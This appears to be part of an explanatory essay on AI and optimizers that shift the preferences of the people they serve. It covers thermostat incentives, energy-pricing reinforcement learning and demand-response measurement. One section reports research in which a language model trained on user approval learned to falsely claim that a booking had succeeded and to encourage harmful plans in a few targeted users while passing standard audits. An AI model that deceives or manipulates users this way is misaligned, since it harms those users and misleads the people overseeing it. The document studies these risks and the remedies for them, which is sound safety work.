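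The length of the summer also matters. If current preferences count, the warm plan is $5 behind after six weeks and $5 ahead after seven. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the person can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximizes current preferences will have an incentive to cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

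That seems to favor making systems shortsighted, but a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Why each choice of preferences fails somewhere

Carroll and colleagues give cases in which maximizing a person's initial preferences is not safe, although it looks safe in the example. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that maximizes his initial preferences encourages these thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another case, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet. By helping him become one, an assistant changes his preferences. He hates living as a poet, but the assistant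 keeps pushing him to continue because it still serves his original ambition.

Scoring each step by the user's preferences at that moment fails in the case of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 but each later one at +100, so the recommender has a net gain by the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on engagement over time come close to maximizing the total of these scores, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

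Optimizing for a person's final preferences is worse, because the system can ignore every objection the person had along the way. Even with a single step, the best policy under this objective changes Bob's preferences so that he approves afterward. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective, since people give the rating after the answer has affected them.

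Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none works in every case. Using the preferences a person would have developed without the system lets those preferences change over time, but doesn't help the person develop better ones. Forbidding any change in preferences often means the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires someone to justify that choice.

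Their most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise likes it at least as well as inaction. The warm summer fails this test because the June family loses $105. Raising the temperature while the house is empty would pass, since both versions of the family save money and neither feels the heat. The drawback is again that in many cases only inaction passes.

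The formal model doesn't determine which changes are good. The same numbers could apply to a child who dreads swimming lessons for four weeks and then loves them, and most parents would sign the child up. For a thermostat, June's preferences seem the better default. If they turn out to be too cautious, the family misses some savings but can still choose them once someone explains them, whereas if the agent goes by August's preferences, the family may never learn that it had a choice.

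### Learned prices in an office

Researchers from Berkeley and Singapore in the SinBerBEST program designed an energy system that could have an incentive to change people. It sets prices for office workers using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise its reward. The prices are in points because workers don't normally pay for the power they use at their desks.

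Jang, Spangher and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Energy Pricing in Office Demand Response*, describe the game. Each worker receives points in line with past energy use and spends them on electricity. Every two weeks the third of players with the best results enter a draw for about $400 in prizes. The controller's action is a list of ten prices, one for each hour of the working day. Its objective is to reduce what the building pays for power, which costs 39 cents per kilowatt-hour in three hours of the day and 9 cents in the others. The reward is:

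reward = −log(cost of the electricity used) − penalty if use falls below a required minimum

In an earlier proposal, *Prospective Experiment for Reinforcement Learning on Demand Response*, Spangher and Spanos instead based the reward on the gap between ideal and actual demand.

Jang and colleagues tested the controller on 500 simulated workers. In the more complex version of the simulation, each worker needs some electricity at fixed times, gives up some uses in the three most expensive hours, and moves others to the cheapest hour nearby. Passing the grid's prices on to these workers saved $45 a day compared with a flat price. The controller's learned prices eventually saved $78 a day. Over ten working days, that comes to $450 for the grid's prices and $780 for the learned prices, or $50 and $380 after paying for the prizes.

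A controller with no prior training needed about 8,000 simulated working days, or 32 years, to beat the grid's prices. One that had first trained on 768,000 simulated days with simpler simulated workers was slightly ahead from the start. In a companion paper, *Using Meta Reinforcement Learning to Bridge the Gap between Simulation and Experiment*, Jang, Spangher and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on many kinds of simulated worker so that it would adapt quickly to a new kind. Its simulated energy costs were about 40% lower than those of a controller with standard training. Jang and colleagues call their models of human behavior "simplistic and likely inaccurate".

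The simulation can't show whether such a controller would learn to change people, because its workers follow fixed rules. In terms of the causal diagram, it has an arrow from prices to behavior but none to preferences. Real workers might become more competitive after a few rounds of prizes, or lose interest. The reward also has no term for comfort, so as long as total use stays above the minimum, a worker who goes without something useful improves the score as much as one who charges a laptop at a cheaper hour.

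Other versions of the game had real players. *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency* (2014) reports on a lighting version that ran in an office for 101 days and saved roughly 601 kilowatt-hours, worth about $73. That is about 22% of what the office would have used without the savings. The paper reports a 27.5% reduction because it divides the savings by the 2,185 kilowatt-hours the office actually used. The office still saved around 3 kilowatt-hours a day while the default brightness was at its usual 90%, so a dimmer default can't explain all the savings.

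*A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization* (Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues, 2017) describes a lighting game with 20 eligible office workers, in which the researchers themselves adjusted the default lighting setting and the points. *Design, Benchmarking and Explainability Analysis of a Game-Theoretic Framework towards Energy Efficiency* (Konstantakopoulos, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in Singapore in 2017 and 2018. Students in university housing could volunteer to play, and the game rewarded them for using less energy than before.

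These games are evidence that awarding points can change how people use their lights and appliances, but not that a learning system can set prices well. A Berkeley dissertation on the project, *Developing and Deploying Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Techniques with Applications in Energy Systems*, describes the office trial of learned prices as still planned. The two real office experiments it discusses compared energy displays and measured whether savings lasted. The $380 figure therefore comes from simulated workers who followed rules that researchers wrote.

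### Language models trained on approval

Language models provide more direct evidence that training can lead a system to exploit an influence incentive, although the users in the best-known experiment are also simulated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, used another language model to generate each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the first model toward the replies that got a thumbs-up.

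In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down on hearing about it. The score therefore depended on what the user believed, and the model could change that belief:

reply → user's belief about the booking → rating → score

The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings it encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks of harmful actions users were considering. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

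Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognize these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This pattern is hard to detect from the model's average behavior. An auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

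When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. So it would be unwise to accept a system's own explanation of why it steered someone.

All of this depends on how the researchers simulated people. They made some users reward harmful advice, and they concede that the setting in which users try a harmful action and enjoy it is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find users who reward harmful advice if they exist, but not how common they are. As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and co-authors, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

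The later paper *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) looks at influence in the opposite direction, from users to the model. A few malicious users who can only rate replies can insert false information that the model then gives to everyone. The paper also cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, as a sign of the risks of learning from user feedback.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. They measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs and behavior change. The distinction is useful because a model can attempt manipulation often and succeed rarely, or the reverse. The study leaves open whether training on feedback taught the models to manipulate people.

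### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train the bad behavior away. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on the standard tests, so it could make an unsafe model look safe. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from making one.

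The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar risk, that training models to produce true statements can reward deception that is harder to detect. Training models to promote people's wellbeing is difficult because people want one thing in the moment and another on reflection. The report also finds limited evidence that teaching people about AI protects them.

Path-specific objectives are meant to remove the incentive to change people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call some parts of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" because it is hard to specify what one wants for them and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The method rewards the system for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. It scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have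 under a default action.

In the thermostat example, the family's tolerance for heat is the delicate part. Once accustomed to heat, the family overrides two events in ten, but the calculation uses its June rate of six in ten whatever the controller does. The controller therefore gains nothing by getting the family used to heat. If the family gets used to heat for some other reason, such as a month in Spain, the designer can update the starting point and the controller may respond to the change.

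Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated recommender whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The users' preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them. The method makes a system safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition the paper calls stability. Household temperature may not meet this condition, since people can get used to a warm room whether or not the controller gains from it.

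The method also needs a number that experiments can't supply once effects extend beyond a single step. July's room temperature affects both July's electricity use and the family's tolerance in August, and no trial can produce one effect without the other, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about people. They also have to list the delicate parts in advance. If they protect tolerance of heat but forget attention, the controller still gains by making its changes at three in the morning, when the family is unlikely to notice.

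Another remedy, which Carroll and other co-authors proposed in 2022, is to estimate the preference shifts that a recommender causes and penalize them. In the invented summer, an agent that maximizes current preferences gains $55 by warming the house, so a $40 penalty for changing the family still leaves it $15 ahead. A $60 penalty would stop it, but it would also stop an agent whose family had asked for help getting used to a warmer house.

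Carroll and colleagues later grouped the 2022 proposal with objectives based on the preferences people would have had without the system. Such objectives require an estimate of those preferences, and they can still favor unwanted influence. For instance, the would-be poet would have his ambition even without the assistant, so an assistant that serves it still pushes him into a life he hates.

Asking people again from time to time doesn't avoid these difficulties because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person whose preferences a system has already changed may ask to stay that way. If the operator asked about the thermostat every month, the family would honestly say yes in August. An operator that wants the answer the family would have given in June has to ask before it starts raising the temperature, and record the reply.

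## Measuring the change and what it displaces

A reply recorded in June shows what the family wanted before the controller started, but not how much the controller changed what the family does. Measuring that change requires an estimate of how much electricity the family would have used without the program. It also requires looking at the hours around the event, because some of the use that a program removes at five o'clock comes back at seven.

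### Four ways to estimate what people would have done

Randomized trials suit events especially well, because an operator can adjust a home on Tuesday and leave it alone on Thursday. Southern California Edison's *Program Year 2025 Load Impact Reports Executive Summary* (2026) describes a thermostat program that split its participants at random into ten groups. Each event adjusted the thermostats in one group, and the other nine served as the comparison. An average event cut demand by 4.3 MW across 7,764 homes, which is about 0.55 kW each, or 31.5%. No household went through more than one event that summer, so the 31.5% applies to a household's first event of the year, and households may react differently by their tenth.

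A utility that has to accept everyone who applies can randomize the invitation instead, a design called randomized encouragement. Suppose it invites a random half of its customers. In the invited half 30% join, and in the other half 10% find the program on their own. During events the invited half draws 1.90 kW per home and the other half 2.00 kW. The invitation brought only a fifth of the invited homes into the program, so the reduction in those homes has to account for the whole difference:

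(2.00 − 1.90) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.5 kW per home

Dividing by a fifth also multiplies any error by five. The calculation fails if the letter leads people to save electricity without joining. Even when it works, it measures the effect only on people who join because they were invited.

Without any randomization, evaluators can look for similar households outside the program. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, a 2026 paper, did this for the Sacramento Municipal Utility District. They matched each participant with the outside household whose use from 3 to 9 p.m. had been closest on five earlier days of similar temperature. Then they compared how much each group changed:

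reduction = (t₀ − t₁) − (c₀ − c₁)

Here t is the participants' use and c is their matches' use, with 0 for the earlier days and 1 for the event. Suppose both groups drew 2.6 kW on the earlier days, and on a very hot event day the participants draw 2.3 kW and their matches 3.0 kW. The participants' use fell by 0.3 kW and their matches' rose by 0.4 kW, so the program cut use by 0.7 kW, more than twice the drop in the participants' own use. Sacramento's actual average cut from 2023 to 2025 was 0.74 kW.

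Matching can use only what the utility has on record. Some Sacramento participants also paid 50 cents more per kilowatt-hour during events, in exchange for a 2-cent discount in most other summer hours. They cut their demand by 0.98 kW. But the utility had recruited customers who would save money on this rate without changing their electricity use, and a few others had asked to join. So Liddell and colleagues can't say how much of the extra reduction came from the price, and they recommend a randomized trial.

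The effect of rebates for efficient appliances is even harder to measure. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* reports that, by common statistical methods, households in Northern California seemed to use more electricity after applying for a rebate. A family that buys a new air conditioner may also be finishing the basement or expecting a child, and comparing its electricity use with a neighbor's won't account for that. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the data utilities usually hold could ever provide a suitable comparison.

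The cheapest method compares a household's electricity use during an event with its own use on earlier days. It produces a figure for each customer, which a program needs if it pays by the kilowatt-hour, and it doesn't require withholding events from anyone. Ameren Missouri, a utility, withheld its first few events from a random subset of participants, then switched to using matched households for comparison, according to ADM Associates (2025).

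An AI company can randomize more easily than a utility because it can turn on a feature for a random tenth of its users within hours. Keeping the comparison group unaffected is harder, because if a feed makes some users angrier, people in the comparison group still read what those users post.

### A ten-day baseline in numbers

Suppose a household used 5, 6, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 6, 5 and 7 kilowatt-hours between 4 and 7 p.m. on the last ten ordinary weekdays. The baseline is the average, 6 kilowatt-hours. On the event day the meter records 4, so the program credits the household with saving 2. That credit is correct only if the household would otherwise have used 6 kilowatt-hours during those hours on the event day.

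| Kilowatt-hours, 4 to 7 p.m. | Baseline | Would have used | Used | Credited saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Hot day | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Household now saves every day | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Household raised its use beforehand | 7.5 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Household raised its use, then did nothing | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |

Utilities call events because the weather is hot, so the hot-day error is systematic. Many programs try to reduce it by averaging only the few earlier days with the highest temperatures or use. The five highest here average 6.6, still far below 9. Liddell and colleagues explain that event days are usually hotter than any ordinary day, so this kind of baseline understates what the program achieved. Machine learning doesn't solve the problem if the model is trained only on ordinary days. Southern California Edison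 points out that when most of the hottest days are event days, models of a customer's ordinary use have to extrapolate to temperatures outside their data. Their estimates are then least reliable on the days when the grid most needs the reduction.

Another correction scales the baseline by the household's use just before the event. If that use was 50% above normal, the baseline of 6 becomes 9, which is right for the hot day. But precooling also raises use just before an event, and the correction would raise the baseline as if hot weather had caused the increase. Past-day baselines can also fail for no obvious reason. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues had to discard some days from a precooling test in 63 California homes because of this.

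A household that learns to save at five o'clock may start doing it every day. This lowers its baseline and hides part of the program's effect. In *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, Todd, Cappers and colleagues studied programs such as critical-peak pricing and found that even the best past-day methods in current use, adjusted for weather, gave biased results.

This error is the most worrying one when judging an AI optimizer. If a system has permanently changed how its users behave, their recent behavior already includes the change, so a comparison with last month will show almost no effect.

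### Raising the baseline on purpose

The household in the table raised its baseline to 7.5 kilowatt-hours by using 3 extra kilowatt-hours on each of five days, which costs $2.70 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the program pays $1 for each kilowatt-hour saved, the higher baseline earns the household an extra $1.50 per event, so it loses money if there is one event and makes money if there are two. Programs usually leave event days out of the baseline, so the baseline stays high as long as the events continue.

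*Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) studies payments of this kind in a randomized trial with 123 households in Anaheim, California. On critical days, the city's utility paid the treated households 35 cents for each kilowatt-hour below a reference level, which it calculated from their peak-hour use on ordinary days. The treated households used about 12% less than the control group in the peak hours of critical days. There were also signs that they used more in peak hours on ordinary days, when extra use raised the reference level, but the trial was too small to measure this effect precisely. Without a control group, the utility would have counted the resulting increase in the reference level as savings.

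Companies have inflated baselines on a much larger scale. Linde has a plant in Indiana that distills oxygen and other gases from the air and needs up to 330 MW. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how the plant sold reductions to the grid operator MISO, which set the plant's baseline from ordinary days within the previous 45. Linde worked out that it could run at a high level for seven days without offering any reduction, then offer one on each of the next 38 days. MISO paid it for the gap between the high baseline and the lower level it had planned to run at anyway. From 2020 Linde also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the resulting gases.

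Linde earned $48.5 million this way over five years, and the local utility that handled its sales received another $7.7 million. Both agreed to return the money, and Linde agreed to pay a $10.5 million penalty. They accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. The utility had passed its share of the cost on to its customers. A few months earlier, a steel company and its utility had settled similar allegations for $27 million, according to Utility Dive.

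FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) found that Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a paper mill in Maine, had turned down its own generator during the five days when New England's grid operator was setting its first baseline. This raised the mill's draw from the grid from 16 to 19 MW, at an extra cost of about $10,000. Days with an accepted offer didn't count toward the baseline, so the mill largely preserved the higher baseline by offering a reduction almost every working day at the lowest permitted price. It collected $379,016 in about six months while operating as usual. FERC ordered it to repay the money and pay a $5 million penalty.

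In both cases the program recorded steady reductions that the grid never received. Linde's plant added to demand part of the time. Linde's staff had to calculate the best schedule, but a learning controller could find it by trial and error.

### Precooling, snapback and the net change

Even a perfect baseline for the event hours leaves out the hours on either side. The net change counts them too:

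net change = reduction during the event − extra use for precooling − snapback

Suppose a three-hour event cuts a home's use by 0.6 kW, which comes to 1.8 kilowatt-hours. Precooling adds 0.5 kilowatt-hours beforehand, and snapback adds 0.2 afterwards:

1.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.1 kilowatt-hours

In this example, about 40% of the reduction is electricity use that only moved to neighboring hours. Huston and colleagues found both kinds of extra use around Ontario's events, so the savings they measured during events overstate the net change.

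Such an event succeeds in reducing the number of power plants needed at 5 p.m. as long as there is spare power at 3 p.m. For fuel savings, the relevant figure in the example is 1.1 kilowatt-hours, not 1.8. Timing also matters, because precooling for a later event would add to the peak on days when demand peaks early. Ontario started two of its nine events at 3 p.m. instead of 4 p.m.

Savings from thermostat events also shrink over the course of an event, as air conditioners restart and some people override the adjustment. Southern California Edison (2020) reports that events from 5 to 9 p.m. in its 2019 program cut use by 1.02, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.24 kilowatt-hours in successive hours, so nearly half of the 2.11 kilowatt-hours saved came in the first hour. The fourth hour adds little to the saving, but the house stays warm for another hour.

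In 2025 the larger of Edison's thermostat vendors precooled homes before every event. Edison's average reduction of 31.5% covers only the event hours, so it doesn't subtract the extra electricity used for precooling or in the snapback afterward. California's rules do require evaluators to estimate the effect in all 24 hours and over the whole season, which a net figure needs. Precooling isn't possible for emergencies called at short notice, so the reduction in an emergency may be smaller than in a planned test.

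In Sacramento, these side effects varied from year to year. The homes that paid event prices had much more snapback than the others in 2023 and 2024, but a similar amount or less in 2025. They also used more electricity for precooling in 2024 and 2025. Liddell and colleagues have no simple explanation, but they conclude that any estimate of the event price's value has to include this extra use. Counting the hours before and after events therefore removes some of those homes' apparent advantage of 0.24 kW.

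A program can reduce peak demand reasonably well but save very little energy. In 2024, Ameren Missouri's thermostat program reached 62% of its peak reduction target and 9% of its energy savings target, according to ADM Associates.

The same arithmetic applies to an app feature that ends people's evening sessions sooner. If users spend 30 fewer minutes on the app at night but 15 more at breakfast, the feature has cut their daily use by 15 minutes, not 30.

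### When every charger starts at midnight

Electric cars can shift far more electricity use than thermostats can, and drivers need only a full battery by morning. This makes it easy to schedule too many cars to charge in the same hour.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kW. If their owners get home at times spread evenly between 5 and 11 p.m. and plug in on arrival, about a third of the cars are charging at any moment for most of the evening, and together they draw 2.3 MW. Now suppose the utility lowers its price at midnight, and every owner sets a timer to start charging then. No cars charge during the evening, but at midnight all 1,000 start together and draw 7 MW, three times the previous peak.

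Simultaneous charging at midnight may be harmless for the grid as a whole, because other use is low then. Local equipment is more vulnerable, because a transformer that serves one street has to carry every charger on it. Bailey, Brown and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with electric-car owners (*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*). Time-of-use prices moved charging out of the peak hours, but they also created new and larger peaks of simultaneous charging that exceeded local limits more often. Letting a central controller schedule the charging avoided the problem, and the owners tolerated it well.

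In the example, a controller could spread the same charging over the six hours after midnight. The cars would again draw about 2.3 MW, and all would be fully charged by 6 a.m. The midnight price succeeds on its metric, the share of charging outside peak hours, but it may still force the utility to replace transformers sooner.

Any optimizer that gives many people the same advice can cause this. A navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street soon fills it with traffic. Tests on a few users won't reveal the problem, because a small group can change its timing or route without crowding anyone.

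### Rebound and the boomerang effect

Snapback happens because a machine has work to catch up on. Economists use "rebound" to describe people choosing to use more of something because it has become cheaper.

For example, a family might run a 3 kW air conditioner for ten hours a day and replace it with one that needs 2 kW. An engineer would predict that daily use will fall from 30 to 20 kilowatt-hours. But each hour of cooling now costs a third less, so the family runs the new unit for twelve hours and uses 24 kilowatt-hours. It saves 6 kilowatt-hours instead of 10, a rebound of 40%.

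Rebound can be larger than the saving. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) studied a Mexican program that helped households replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what earlier analyses had predicted, and new air conditioners increased it. Many people want more cooling from an air conditioner but seldom from a refrigerator. The Northern California rebates suggest, though, that a rise in use after a purchase isn't always rebound, because the family's life may have changed too.

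Rebound means that a program aimed at saving energy has partly missed its goal, but the household benefits by getting two more hours of cooling that it considers worth the price. Snapback brings the household no such benefit, since the air conditioner is only restoring the usual temperature.

The boomerang effect comes from information instead of price. Schultz and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left messages at about 290 California homes comparing each household's electricity use with the neighborhood average. Heavy users cut back, but households that learned they were below average started using more. Other below-average households got the same message with a hand-drawn smiling face, and for them the increase largely disappeared. Comparing these two groups matters because households whose use is unusually low one week tend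 to use more the next week even without a message.

The effect did not reappear when utilities sent such comparisons on a large scale. Allcott (2011), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, analyzed randomized trials of home energy reports covering about 600,000 households. The reports cut use by around 2% on average. The tenth of households that had used the most cut back by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least by 0.3%. But these reports also praised low users, much as the smiling face did. The trials therefore show that the combined message doesn't increase light users' consumption on average, but not whether a comparison alone would.

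An average saving can hide a boomerang effect, in which some people use more electricity after receiving the message. If heavy users save 3 kilowatt-hours a week and an equal number of light users add 1, the average saving is 1 kilowatt-hour, and the program meets its metric even though it increased electricity use in half its audience. An evaluator can find this only by splitting the results by how much electricity people used before the message, and by deciding on the split in advance.

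### Improving the hour that counts

Because thermostat events fade, a utility that needs a steady reduction has an awkward resource. Under the rules that apply to Sacramento's utility, a program earns credit toward the capacity the utility must hold only for its lowest hour in a four-hour event. The utility therefore tried staggering, which means adjusting some homes in the first hour and bringing in others later. Liddell and colleagues compared staggered homes with homes that all started together in four events in 2024:

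| Reduction per home, kW | All at once | Staggered |
|---|---|---|
| Highest hour | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| Lowest hour | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Average over the event | 0.70 | 0.54 |

With staggering, the reduction that earns credit rose by 41%, but the total reduction fell from 2.80 to 2.16 kilowatt-hours per home. In one three-hour event in 2025, for which the utility chose the groups itself, staggering didn't improve even the credited measure. The lowest hourly reduction was 0.50 kW with or without it, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.61 kW. Ameren Missouri also staggered its reductions to suit MISO's rules, and ADM Associates report that doing so lowers the average.

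Nobody hid anything here, and the higher minimum is a real benefit if a shortage lasts all four hours, because an ordinary event reduces demand least in the fourth hour. But Liddell and colleagues argue that the need for a flat reduction comes from the crediting rules and from planning software that can't handle a varying one, not from the grid itself. If a shortage is severe for a single hour, the utility would do better to adjust every home at once and get the 1.32 kW reduction. An optimizer scored on the reduction in its lowest hour would stagger the homes in both cases.

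## Testing whether the change lasts after the steering stops

A thermostat event lasts a few hours, but a program that runs for years may change people in ways that outlast the program. Persistence is the part of a behavior change that remains after the steering stops. It differs from habituation, in which people respond less and less while the steering continues. Households that receive letters comparing them with their neighbors can keep saving energy for years, and much of the saving remains after the letters stop. Repeated appeals to save power can lose nearly all their effect after half a dozen requests.

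### The withdrawal test

The most direct way to measure persistence is to stop the steering for some people at random and keep measuring everyone. This works best with three groups: a control group that never receives the program, a continued group that keeps receiving it, and a dropped group that receives it for a while and then no longer does. Suppose that before the stop, both program groups use 0.9 kilowatt-hours a day less than the control group. A year after the stop, the control group uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, the dropped group 29.4 and the continued group 29.1.

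persistence = saving after the stop ÷ saving before the stop = 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 67%

The remaining 0.3 kilowatt-hours is what the utility gains by continuing.

Choosing at random who leaves the program matters because people who leave on their own may have been saving less to begin with. The control group matters because savings vary with the weather, so a mild winter could make them appear to fade. A utility that stops the program for everyone has no continuing group for comparison, so it can't tell what further steering would have added. Thomas, Huber and Smith, in *Residential Behavioral Program Persistence Effects in Pennsylvania*, studied two utilities that ended their home energy reports in 2013 and restarted them in 2015, after the state's regulator ordered an analysis of whether the savings had lasted.

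### What happens after each letter

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, applied the full test to home energy reports, using three randomized trials with 234,000 households. Opower, which produces the reports for utilities, ran the trials. The reports began in 2008 and 2009 and came by mail monthly or quarterly. After about two years, they stopped for a random third of the households that had been getting them.

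One of the three utilities had meters that recorded use every day, so Allcott and Rogers could see what happened after each letter. Within about ten days of the first letter, households had cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, a little over 1%. Among households on the quarterly schedule, about half of that cut was gone within two months. After the next letter, households cut back again and then their use rose again, a cycle that Allcott and Rogers call "action and backsliding".

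Each of the first four letters cut use by almost 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day. Just before the fifth letter, households that received letters quarterly were saving 0.35 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with the 0.79 they would have saved if all four cuts had lasted. Households that received them monthly had less time to return to old habits between letters, and were saving 0.52 out of a possible 0.74.

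After the fourth letter, the cycle nearly disappeared. The immediate cut in electricity use shrank to less than a fifth of its earlier size, and Allcott and Rogers could no longer detect any slipping back afterward. Yet the total saving kept growing, so an analyst who looked only at the week after each mailing would wrongly conclude that the program had worn off.

Allcott and Rogers think the early letters worked mainly as reminders. In their account, people turned off lights for a week or two and then lost motivation, while repeated letters gradually built habits or led people to buy more efficient equipment. People may instead have tried the letters' tips and dropped the ones that weren't worth the trouble, which would be sensible. Allcott and Rogers consider this less likely because people began slipping within two weeks, usually before a bill could show what their effort had saved.

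### Two years of letters, then none

In the second year, the letters cut average household electricity use by 0.64 to 0.85 kilowatt-hours a day, depending on the utility. Households whose letters stopped still saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day on average, or 2% of their use, over the following two to three years. Their savings shrank by 10 to 20% a year, four to eight times more slowly than they had shrunk between the first few letters.

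Households that kept getting the letters saved 50 to 60% more over the same period than those that had been dropped. Their savings kept growing at two of the utilities and fell slightly at the third, which had switched to two letters a year. The extra savings at the third utility still cost less, at 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 cents at the utilities that kept their original schedules.

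Regulators' analysts had typically assumed that savings ended when the letters stopped. Under that assumption, two years of letters saved 405 to 628 kilowatt-hours per household. The estimate rises to 1,004 to 1,487 kilowatt-hours if it includes savings after the letters stopped.

To see what such a decay rate means, take a household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day and is saving 2% when the letters stop. If the saving falls by 15% in the first year, it is 1.7% a year later. What happens next depends on the shape of the decay:

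| Years after the last letter | Falls by the same amount each year | Falls by 15% of what is left | Half is permanent, half fades by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.70% | 1.70% | 1.70% |
| 2 | 1.40% | 1.45% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 1.34% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.89% | 1.17% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.39% | 1.03% |

If the saving falls by the same amount each year, it reaches zero after six years and eight months and totals 730 kilowatt-hours. If it instead falls each year by 15% of what is left, half remains after a little over four years, and the total eventually approaches 1,350 kilowatt-hours. Allcott and Rogers assume a steady fall, but their data can't show which pattern is right, because the typical statistical error in their estimates, about 0.3% of a household's use, is larger than the gap between any two columns at three years. So "15% a year" describes the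 first few years fairly well, but it is a poor basis for predicting the saving in the tenth.

The last column of the table describes a household that has made a permanent change, such as sealing a drafty door, and has also picked up a habit that fades. The two effects are hard to separate using electricity readings from the same family in the same house.

### What movers leave behind

When people move, they take their habits with them but usually leave behind physical improvements such as weather stripping. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, used this to work out how much of the saving from home energy reports came from habits and how much from changes to the home. When a resident closed the electricity account, Opower stopped sending letters to that home and didn't start again for the next resident, but the meter kept recording electricity use.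 Any remaining difference between homes that had received letters and control homes therefore came from something that had stayed in the building.

The data cover about 1.8 million homes in 38 randomized trials with customers of 21 energy providers. In 139,908 of those homes, the first resident moved out after at least four reports had gone out in the trial. On average, the move came 16 months into the trial, and the researchers could follow the home for another 13 months.

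Before the move, the letters cut electricity use by 2.14%. Afterwards, with new people in the home and no letters, use was still 1.11% lower than in control homes. Brandon and colleagues treat the effect before the move as the sum of two parts:

effect before the move = habit + technology

effect after the move = technology

Technology therefore accounts for 1.11 points and habit for the other 1.03. That makes technology 51.9% of the total, with a wide 95% range of roughly 26 to 78%. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the data would also fit a third or two-thirds.

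The split depends on three assumptions:

1. The letters did not affect residents' decisions to move.
2. The letters did not affect what kind of people moved in, so the newcomers' habits were the same on average in both groups of homes.
3. Whatever technology people adopted because of the letters stayed in the home and went on saving as much as before.

The first assumption looks safe, since the same share of homes, 7.7%, entered the sample of movers whether or not they had received letters. The third is more doubtful, because some people take their light bulbs with them when they move. If it is wrong, the estimate understates how much technology mattered, and correcting it would strengthen the main finding.

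The second assumption could fail in a more damaging way if thrifty buyers preferred the homes that had received letters, because their savings would be mistaken for the effect of technology in those homes. Brandon and colleagues argue that buyers would hardly have noticed a door sweep and seldom knew how much electricity a home had used. Only 274 of the homes were subject to a rule requiring sellers to disclose energy bills.

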